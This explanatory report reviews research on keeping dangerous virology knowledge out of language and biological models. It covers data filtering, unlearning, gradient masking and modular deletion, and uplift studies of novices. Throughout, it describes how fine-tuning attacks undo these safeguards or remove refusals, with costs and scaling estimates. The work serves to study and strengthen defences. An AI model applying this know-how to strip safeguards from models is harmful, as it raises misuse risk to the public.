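| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Writing the open-book test and the false documents | Closed, through an interface |
| Computing power | Everything | Pretraining under a $476,000 contract; donated chips for developing the filter; a research cluster for the attacks |

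The team released its code and 18 models, including the matching unfiltered model, the filtered versions and several with circuit breaking added. As a precaution, it withheld the documents that the filter had removed. The original web pages are public, so this mainly means that an attacker would have to do the sorting themselves.

EleutherAI released the *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* for research on pretraining, interpretability and unlearning. A university group that can't afford to train such models can download a matched pair and compare a model that never learned virology with one whose knowledge of it was suppressed. The released weights are valuable for this work because the models' training history is known. The models are weaker than other open models of their size, so releasing them gave attackers very little.

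Only two of the inputs in the table, Llama and ModernBERT, were finished models released by others, and neither had to be a frontier model. Another competent model could have listed the keywords, including a closed one if its safeguards allowed thousands of questions about pathogens. The team used closed models for other tasks without difficulty, such as using OpenAI's o3 to identify questions that make no sense without their answer options.

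Another group could still repeat this experiment if companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, but it would have much more trouble without open text collections, the labelled papers or several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing. A closed company has all of these in-house, and Anthropic has run its own filtering experiment, but outsiders can check such work only if the company shares the data and the models. Training a matched pair of 70-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text would take about ten times as much computing as the pair in this experiment, and access to a frontier model's weights would not reduce that amount.

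## What have open protein and genome models shown about data filtering?

A biological foundation model learns from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Proteins are chains of amino acids and DNA is a chain of nucleotides, so researchers can write both as strings of letters and train a model to predict missing letters, much as a language model predicts words. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein or to design new proteins, and the same abilities might help an expert alter a virus. Most biological models are far smaller than chatbots, so a research team can complete the many matched training runs that a filtering experiment needs.

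In a 2026 survey, the research group Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 AI models used in biology and released since September 2024. Developers had published the weights of about 23% of them, but the models that other people build on often have public weights. Of 253 models fine-tuned from an earlier one, 58 started from ESM-2, an open-weight family of protein models.

Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Among biology-specific models, the share was 1.4%. The survey's percentages imply that about 17 biology-specific models had safeguards and that about six of those were trained on filtered data. A language model extracted most of this information from papers. People checked every entry where it found a safeguard but few where it found none, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

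### Leaving out the viruses

Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and the chip company Nvidia released in February 2025, is one of two well-known models with filtered data. It was trained on more than 9 trillion nucleotides of DNA, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) said the model would not give productive answers about these pathogens. Arc also released the weights, training data and code, so Evo 2 has an open training stack.

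ESM3-open is the public version of the protein model ESM3. Its developers removed sequences from its training data if they were found only in viruses or came from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Evo 2's developers showed that the released model was poor at predicting the viruses they had excluded from its training data. Because the weights were public, outsiders could test whether modifying the model would improve its predictions of those viruses.

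In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is roughly 1 divided by the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next letter. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that guesses among DNA's four letters has a perplexity of 4.

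On 12 human viruses kept out of the fine-tuning, the released model had a median perplexity of 3.83, barely better than guessing. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses had a median of 3.55, which means it gave the correct letter a probability of about 28%, compared with about 26% for the released model. The control copy's median was 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

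The other test gave a clearer result. Black and colleagues checked whether the models could identify mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus absent from every copy's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while the released model and the control did no better than chance. Fine-tuning had restored some ability, but Evo 2 was still a worse choice than a tool built for this task, which scored 0.8. The team also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, which may have lowered its scores.

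*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) tested the same version of Evo 2 more broadly. Its framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, ranks mutations by their effect on a virus, and predicts how severe an infection will be.

Less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip lowered Evo 2's perplexity on some viral species excluded from its original training data to its level on harmless sequences. These species were not in the fine-tuning data but were closely related to viruses that were. In two cases with more distant relatives, much longer fine-tuning lowered perplexity by about 20% in one and made no significant difference in the other.

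The team compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. About 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered viruses from its training data.

Wei and colleagues got almost the same score, 0.159, by training a simple predictor on Evo 2's activations, without changing the model itself. They concluded that the model had learned relevant knowledge despite the filter. This is probably true to some extent, but their control weakens the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10 with the same method. Much of the score may therefore have come from the labelled examples used to train the predictor.

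The team did not present Evo 2 as a practical danger. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use.

### How good would Evo 2 have been without the filter?

Neither study could determine how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored, so it is hard to say how much of the filter's effect fine-tuning undid. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164. If an unfiltered model would have scored 0.17, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the protection. If it would have scored 0.45, most of the protection remained. If it would have scored 0.034, the filter had no effect, and fine-tuning taught the model something new.

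ESM-2 is a poor substitute for the missing model because it differs from Evo 2 in design and processes proteins instead of DNA. It is also weaker on viral proteins than several other protein models, so matching its score is a low bar.

Arc published its data and code, so in principle anyone could train an otherwise identical model without the data filtering. But Arc used more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for several months. At $4 per chip-hour, running 2,000 chips for three months would cost about $17 million.

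Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided the problem by working with much smaller models. Many of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and two had worked with Black on the Evo 2 study. The team trained models with the ESM-2 architecture from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a public protein database and others on filtered versions of it, keeping everything else the same.

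The four filters were nested. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, the second removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third removed all viral proteins. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The team tried all four at the smaller model sizes but only the two widest at 3 billion parameters.

Each model did three tasks. It filled in hidden amino acids, the protein version of language modelling, and ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. For the third, the team trained a simple predictor on the model's internal signals to tell which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. The filtered models did worse on all three tasks for viral proteins, and the drop in performance was greater in larger models.

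| Parameters | Change in mutation ranking (correlation) | Change in contact prediction (percentage points) | Computing cost to restore language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Not significant | −1.58 | About $1 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.70 | About $14–15 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.80 | $47–79 |

The table combines results for the two widest filters. The costs for the two smaller models are calculated from the team's published figures, using its rate for converting between computing and dollars.

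Filtering out viral proteins reduced performance on viral mutations more in larger models, because larger models performed better without filtering. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 at ranking viral mutations. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on this task, but 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins. Studies of filtered language models have found a similar trend with size.

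The filters did very little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. Perplexity on these proteins changed by less than 1% at every model size, and the largest filtered models became slightly better at predicting contacts in them.

Filtering can also work when it removes very little data. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the database and raised a 650-million-parameter model's perplexity on viral proteins by about 11%. The widest removed 4.8% and raised it by about 17%.

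The effects behind these averages varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77% of the loss in language modelling among the families with enough data to judge. That family supplied only 6 of the 31 viral experiments used to test mutation ranking, but accounted for more than half of the total loss on that test. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had hurt mutation ranking. In another family, with nine experiments, mutation ranking hardly changed. Most of the effect on language modelling fell on human viruses that the team does not class as pathogens of concern. A developer who reports only the average could therefore overstate how much a filter protects against the viruses that matter most.

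The team trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also trained for less than a third as long as ESM-2's original developers, and the gap on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have lost more performance on them.

### Less than $80 to undo

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. Each filtered model had an unfiltered twin, so they defined recovery as the point where the filtered model did as well as its twin. Even for the largest model, restoring language modelling took at most 20 hours on a single H100 chip, or $79. Restoring the average score for mutation ranking took less than a third of that. The fine-tuned model of 650 million parameters got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, with perplexity up by 1–3%, which would hardly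 matter to an attacker. Further training recovered part of the largest model's lost ability even without viral data, although its unfiltered twin improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* had not fully recovered after an attack that Maiwald and colleagues price at about $50. One likely reason for the difference is that public databases already hold the protein sequences, sorted by virus, so an attacker can use the same material that the filter removed. The $79 cost excludes the work of collecting the sequences, an omission the team considers reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other kinds of data.

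The cost of undoing the filter rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The biggest biology-specific model that Epoch AI mentions has 100 billion parameters. If cost rose in proportion to size from the 3-billion-parameter figure, undoing the filter in a model that big would take about $2,600. If it rose with the square of size, which is closer to what happened between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the figure would be about $88,000. Both extrapolations are rough, but a well-funded group could afford either amount.

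This experiment needed public sequences, a well-documented model design and time on a British national supercomputer, but not anyone's released weights. The team withheld its own weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code because the findings could help someone undo a filter. Outsiders were able to attack the unlearned language models that other researchers had posted, but to attack these models they would first have to retrain them from the paper's description.

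### Filtering as a reason to release weights

Developers have sometimes pointed to filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The protein results support only a weak version of that argument. Filtering makes the model worse at what the filter is meant to block, and outside virology the model remains almost as useful to ordinary users. That may be enough to stop someone who uses the downloaded model without modifying it. But a developer who wants to claim that a released model lacks an ability should test it after fine-tuning it on the data that was filtered out. For models of this size, the computing would cost less than $80.

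Releasing Evo 2 may have been reasonable anyway. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black call filtering on its own increasingly brittle and want developers of powerful biological models to verify their users. They still judge the misuse risk from Evo 2 to be low, even after fine-tuning, because other public models already perform better. This argument is about marginal risk, so it would hold even if Arc had filtered nothing, but it would not cover a future model that predicted viruses better than any other.

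Filtering also makes models less useful to people who study outbreaks. University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* describes how researchers used ESM-2 and a single sequence of a virus to identify where mutations were likely to accumulate in one of its proteins. The model could do this partly because it had learned from related viruses. With a filtered model, these researchers would first have to restore what the filter had removed. They could do so as easily as an attacker could, so the filter would inconvenience both without reliably stopping either.

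Restricting access to data may work better than removing it from one model at a time. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, performance at 650 million parameters fell mainly on those families. The models could not readily generalise to them from the others. Dong (2026), in *ViroBench*, likewise found that the diversity of the training data mattered more than model size for genome models on viral tasks. Both findings support the proposal in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) to restrict access to a narrow set of newly created pathogen data. The proposal can't do much about sequences that are already public, which were enough to largely undo the filters in Maiwald and colleagues' models and to improve some of Evo 2's predictions about viruses.

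A developer can also keep the weights private, though this protects less if others can easily build an equivalent model. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can do this using only the limited information that developers of closed tools publish.

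## Must a test model hold dangerous knowledge?

Researchers who build safeguards against biological misuse rarely test them on dangerous knowledge. As stand-ins, they use WMDP's questions, viral protein sequences or, in one case, the Spanish language. If these stand-ins are good enough, researchers can develop safeguards in public without anyone releasing a model that could help build a weapon. WMDP's developers took this view when they wrote questions closely related to the dangerous facts but left those facts out.

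The opposing view is that making a weapon takes more than facts. Someone also has to plan the project, work out why an experiment failed, and have tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. A safeguard that makes a model fail a quiz might not reduce its ability to help with the rest. Which view is right depends on the research question.

### Removing ordinary biology

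*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) develops a method called selective gradient masking using no material more hazardous than Wikipedia. The method addresses a weakness of data filtering, which is that a model still learns from any document the filter misses.

Before training, the trainer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic. Training normally computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. The method changes this step according to how a classifier has labelled the text.

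| Text | While the model reads it | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | The whole model runs | Only the reserved part |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The reserved part is off | Only the rest of the model |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The whole model runs | All of them |

After training, the trainer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes the knowledge stored in them. The rest of the model still works because its training included ordinary text with those weights switched off.

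A filter would fail on the unlabelled text. Biology that the classifier missed can in principle change any weight. But once the reserved part has specialised in biology, the missed documents mostly change that part too, so deleting it at the end removes much of what the model learned from them.

To measure this, Shilov and colleagues first made Spanish the unwanted topic. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When they left out the labels on a fifth of it, about 144 million tokens, the finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The share that leaked through was therefore

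965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage would be 100% with a filter that missed the same documents. It also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The team then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general performance, this model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. Restoring its biology knowledge to the level of an unprotected model took 350 steps of fine-tuning. It took the same number of steps for a model trained on strictly filtered data, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and only 50 for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The team's method required roughly 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

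A dangerous model would have added nothing to the Spanish experiment. Spanish was a better subject than weapons knowledge because the team knew exactly which documents were Spanish and could hide a chosen share of them. But the Wikipedia result shows only that the model is worse at predicting biology text. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small to give meaningful results even on WMDP. They also expect the method, like filtering, to fail when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

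### When a low score is not reassuring

WMDP is closer to the real concern, but its scores partly measure how well a model picks up cues unrelated to biology, such as answer length. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right, nearly as many as the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which got about half. A safeguard could lower a model's score considerably just by making it worse at picking up such cues.

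The format of the test can also change which defence looks best. In the same study, circuit breaking suppressed multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but filtering did slightly better on the fill-in version, which hid the options. The ranking also reversed between formats when the team attacked the models' activations.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests and compared many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz. They argue that a poor score on such benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret. This seems right for an ordinary model, since one that doesn't know the facts of virology is unlikely to be much help in fixing a failing virology experiment.

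I don't think a low quiz score is good evidence that a model lacks practical skill if someone has trained the model to do badly on the quiz. Factual recall and practical skill usually go together because a model learns both from the same kind of text, but unlearning aimed at the quiz's topics can separate them. Filtering whole documents out of the training data is less open to this objection because it removes worked examples along with the facts, though the objection still needs to be tested there.

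### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why a procedure went wrong. Many questions include images, and the writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody can find online. Ho and Berg consider the test substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP because it measures tacit knowledge that would matter for making animal viruses.

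Its format also makes guessing harder. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question right with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. When SecureBio introduced the test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

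Open-weight models now do far better than that. The company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. The report gives results for 13 models on the current version's 107 text-only questions. Experts scored 21.1%, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%.

Anyone can already download a model that outscores specialists on a written troubleshooting test. A researcher needs only prompts and replies to give a model this test, unless they also want to tamper with the model first.

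### Studies with people

Researchers measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary sources. A model's own score doesn't measure this difference.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the Virology Capabilities Test and several similar tests to ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. The participants alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. They scored 27.7% on the virology questions with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The group was small, but the gap was large and appeared on most of the other tests too. The exception was a long design exercise for which all participants received the key published paper. The models gave no advantage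 on that exercise, perhaps because much of their usual benefit comes from finding the right information.

Results differed in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models for eight weeks. The novices worked in a laboratory without an instructor, on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

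With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to finish and 12% of the others. The group with models got further through most of the procedures, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

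The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with these models did about five times as well on the virology questions as those without them, but were no more likely to finish the laboratory sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test is therefore also a stand-in, though a better one than WMDP.

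Amazon's study sits between a quiz and a laboratory. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write hypothetical attack plans, which nobody carried out. About a quarter of them worked on biology, and the others on chemical, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Each scenario had three groups:

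- The control group wrote a plan in one day using ordinary internet search.
- The treatment group wrote a plan in one day with the model.
- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day.

Comparing the treatment group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans shows whether the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps people improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The team counted uplift as material only if some measure of quality rose in both comparisons by at least 10% of its scale, and by more than chance would explain.

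Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and biology gave the least cause for concern. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, but even the chemical plans showed no material uplift. A model's ability to explain a subject is evidently a poor measure of how much it improves its users' plans.

No group revised its plan without the model, so the crossover group's improvement could come partly from four more hours of work. The extra time would make the model look more helpful than it was, so it doesn't undermine the reassuring result for biology.

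Reflection ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people with no science background spent five hours planning how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't really support this because it had no group without a model, a flaw that also weakened the 2023 hackathon. Beam is also trained to refuse such requests, so the low scores may partly reflect refusals that a user with the weights could remove.

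| Evidence | What it measures | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Factual recall | Prompts, ideally with answer probabilities |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting on paper | Prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices' answers to expert questions | Hosted models with their usual safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices' laboratory work | Hosted models with safety classifiers off |
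| Gupta and colleagues | Novices' plans, as experts judge them | Amazon's own unreleased model |
| Reflection's trial | Novices' plans, as an expert judges them | Reflection's own unreleased model and Kimi K3 |

None of these measurements required outsiders to have a model's weights. But the laboratory trial needed more than an ordinary account, because the developer controls a hosted model's safety classifiers.

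### Which research needs a capable model?

Harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge work well for developing a method. Using Spanish or Wikipedia as the stand-in, a researcher can learn whether a training procedure puts knowledge where it should, what drawbacks it has and how quickly fine-tuning reverses it. Failures on stand-ins are more informative than successes, because real capability may be spread more widely through a model than the stand-in knowledge is. For example, fine-tuning on ten harmless examples brought back most of what RMU was supposed to have removed, which was enough to show, without a weapons test, that RMU was unsafe for open weights.

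Researchers can also use stand-ins to compare defences, as long as they test every defence against the same attacks and use more than one test format. This ranks the defences but doesn't show that the best one is good enough.

A safeguard can be certified only on a model that would give useful help with misuse if the safeguard were absent. The models in *Deep Ignorance* probably had little such help to give. A more convincing experiment would give one group of people a capable model with the safeguard, a second group the same model without it, and a third group only the internet. For an open-weight release, researchers should also make a serious attempt to undo the safeguard in the first group's model before the experiment. Selective gradient masking might reduce the training needed to produce both versions, since a single run yields a model with the unwanted knowledge, and deleting the parameters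 that hold that knowledge yields a model without it.

Estimating the risk that remains after release also requires a capable model, along with human participants or at least tests of practical skill. A model too weak to help anyone will look safe whether or not its safeguards work.

Neither task requires public weights. Before release, a developer can attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or give outside evaluators access to a helpful-only version. Amazon nearly certified a safeguard this way. After the radiological result, it added safety training and updated its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the threshold on retesting. For an open-weight model, private testing has the further advantage that the developer can still decide against release.

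But private testing leaves outsiders dependent on the developer. Nobody else can repeat Amazon's retest because the paper doesn't name the model. With public weights, other groups could attack the safeguard themselves, as they did with RMU.

Researchers studying troubleshooting skill can do much of this without further model releases. GLM-5.2 and Beam already do better than virologists on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and adding a safeguard to a copy of either gives an attacker nothing new. Model size is the more immediate obstacle. Beam has 501 billion parameters, while researchers have tested most unlearning methods on models with 7 or 8 billion.

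## Do results from small open models hold for frontier systems?

A result from a small model can carry over to a large one in three ways: the method still works, its effect stays the same size, or it still outperforms the same alternatives. A developer choosing between two safeguards mainly needs their ranking to hold, while one arguing that a release is safe needs to know the size of the effect, which is harder to predict.

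Attacks have so far carried over well from small models to larger ones. Fine-tuning removed the refusals of Llama 2 at both 7 and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI used it to remove those of gpt-oss-120b. It is less clear whether defences carry over, and in 2026 several teams trained families of models of increasing size to find out.

### Filtering token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to use data filtering to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to have them.

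A document filter keeps or drops each document as a whole. Rathi and Radford's classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of documents, though often only a few. About half of the tokens in the documents that such a filter would drop were unrelated to medicine. Filtering by document therefore lets some medical text through and discards a lot of other text. Their alternative filters each token separately. In the milder version, the model still receives medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. The stronger version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

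They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, the slowdown is 30×. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30× with document filtering and more than 7,000× with the stronger token filter. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Only the largest models were good enough to test with exam questions, because the smaller ones did badly even without a filter. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model wrote that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

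Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo each defence, which the 7,000× figure does not show. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted other medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the stronger token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. As models got larger, the fine-tuning needed fell as a share of the original training for every method. It fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew.

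### Removable modules up to 5 billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is closely related to selective gradient masking. GRAM adds four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's specialised code. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology modules, but updates the shared part of the model only about half the time. Deleting the virology modules after training removes much of the model's knowledge of virology. One training run gives 16 possible combinations of subjects, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

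Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, starting at 50 million parameters, and kept the amount of specialised text at 1% of the amount of general text. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. They suggest that a small model gets better at reading nuclear physics mostly by learning general English, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model has more to gain from the physics itself, which a filter can remove.

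This is good evidence that the effect of filtering does not fade between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. However, the comparison across sizes covers models that kept virology and lost the other three subjects, so it does not show how the effect of removing biology changes with model size. The team also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

The evidence on tamper resistance is weaker. Roland and colleagues attacked every model with the same 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens. That was more than a fifth of the 2.4 million tokens on each subject used to train an ordinary model of the smallest size, but about 0.2% of the 248 million used for one of the largest size. A fixed attack is bound to recover less of what a larger model is missing, so some of the apparent gain in resistance comes from the design of the test. They did not continue the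 attack until the models recovered, so it is unknown how much training a full reversal would take.

The ranking of methods also depended on how complete the labels were. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering removed about the same amount of knowledge about the unwanted subjects. The team then hid half of the labels when training 400-million-parameter models. The filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, while the GRAM model did only as well as an ordinary model does after 60%. A company that sorts trillions of tokens will also have imperfect labels, so a ranking based on perfect ones might not hold for its models even if size made no difference.

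### Do larger models relearn faster?

The result from gpt-oss, a much larger model, looks less encouraging. OpenAI filtered its training data, but this did not make the model noticeably worse at biology. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering and suspect that success may depend on implementation details. Rathi and Radford's experiments support that suspicion. When they deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text could compensate for a poor classifier, but it somewhat reduced the model's general ability. A careless or narrow filter could therefore explain the gpt-oss result even if model size had no effect.

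Filtering could still work less well on larger models. They learn more from each example, so they might pick up a subject from the few documents that a filter missed, or relearn it with less fine-tuning. They are also better at inferring missing facts from related ones, and a model meant to help biologists has to know many related facts. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to a certain size and less effective beyond it.

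The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that put a price on the *Deep Ignorance* attack uses a power law to describe how these effects might add up:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

Here C is the cost of undoing a safeguard in a model with N parameters, C₀ is the known cost in a model with N₀ parameters, and k measures how quickly the cost rises with size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

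The computing needed to fine-tune on a given amount of text is roughly proportional to model size. So k is about 1 if large and small models need the same amount of text to recover, lower if larger models need less, and higher if they need more.

The essay starts from $200 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its target for the cost of an attack, $10,000 in three years' time, means about $27,000 today if only hardware gets cheaper, or about $700,000 if training methods improve too. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the first case requires

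27,000 = 200 × 10ᵏ, so k = log₁₀(135) ≈ 2.1

The table gives the k that a safeguard would need under other assumptions.

| Cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, cheaper hardware only | 70 billion, better methods too | 700 billion, cheaper hardware only | 700 billion, better methods too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

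The $200 is a lower limit. But many of the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to fine-tune than one would expect from their total size.

### Measurements of k

The essay's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. A few now exist, but none comes from a model anywhere near 70 billion parameters.

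*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained language models of four sizes and again used medicine as the unwanted subject. Its method first filters out the most strongly medical documents. Then, every 50 pretraining steps, it trains the model to predict some of the removed documents less well. The study compared this method with three other defences by measuring how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

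The table shows the results in millions of tokens. For each row, k is calculated from the smallest and largest models, assuming compute is proportional to tokens times parameters.

| Defence | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
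| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.8 |

Larger models needed slightly less text to recover from document filtering, as the argument about faster learning predicts, but five times as much to recover from DETER. There is therefore no single k for tamper resistance, and a defence that looks only moderately better in a small model may be far better in a larger one. The ranking also changed slightly, with RMU just ahead of token filtering at the smallest size and behind it at all the others. Glarou and Jaggi used a stronger token filter and a weaker setting of DETER at 1.03 billion parameters, so the last two values of k are especially rough.

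The amounts of text are also tiny. Undoing DETER in the largest model would take about 40 seconds on one H100 chip and cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used for their protein models. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion parameters, the cost would still be only about $5,000.

The filtered model here recovered after 100,000 tokens, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not recovered after about 300 million. Model size can't account for much of this 3,000-fold difference. The teams used different subjects and filters, but they also defined recovery differently. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, a model may mostly need to learn how such papers are written, whereas answering WMDP's questions requires specific facts. A figure for tamper resistance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined recovery,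 and that definition may matter more than the number of parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues' results imply a k of about 1.2 to 1.5 for restoring language modelling between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. They had expected larger models to recover from less data. The larger models did improve faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they had also lost more to the filter, and this loss outweighed the faster improvement. k may fall as models grow, though, because the figures from 650 million parameters upwards imply only 0.7 to 1.2.

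These values may not apply to language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, whereas developers usually train larger language models on more. This may explain why, as models got larger, recovery took a growing share of the original training in their study but a shrinking share in Rathi and Radford's. If larger models need somewhat more data to recover, that data is a larger share of a fixed training set but can be a smaller share of one that grows with the model.

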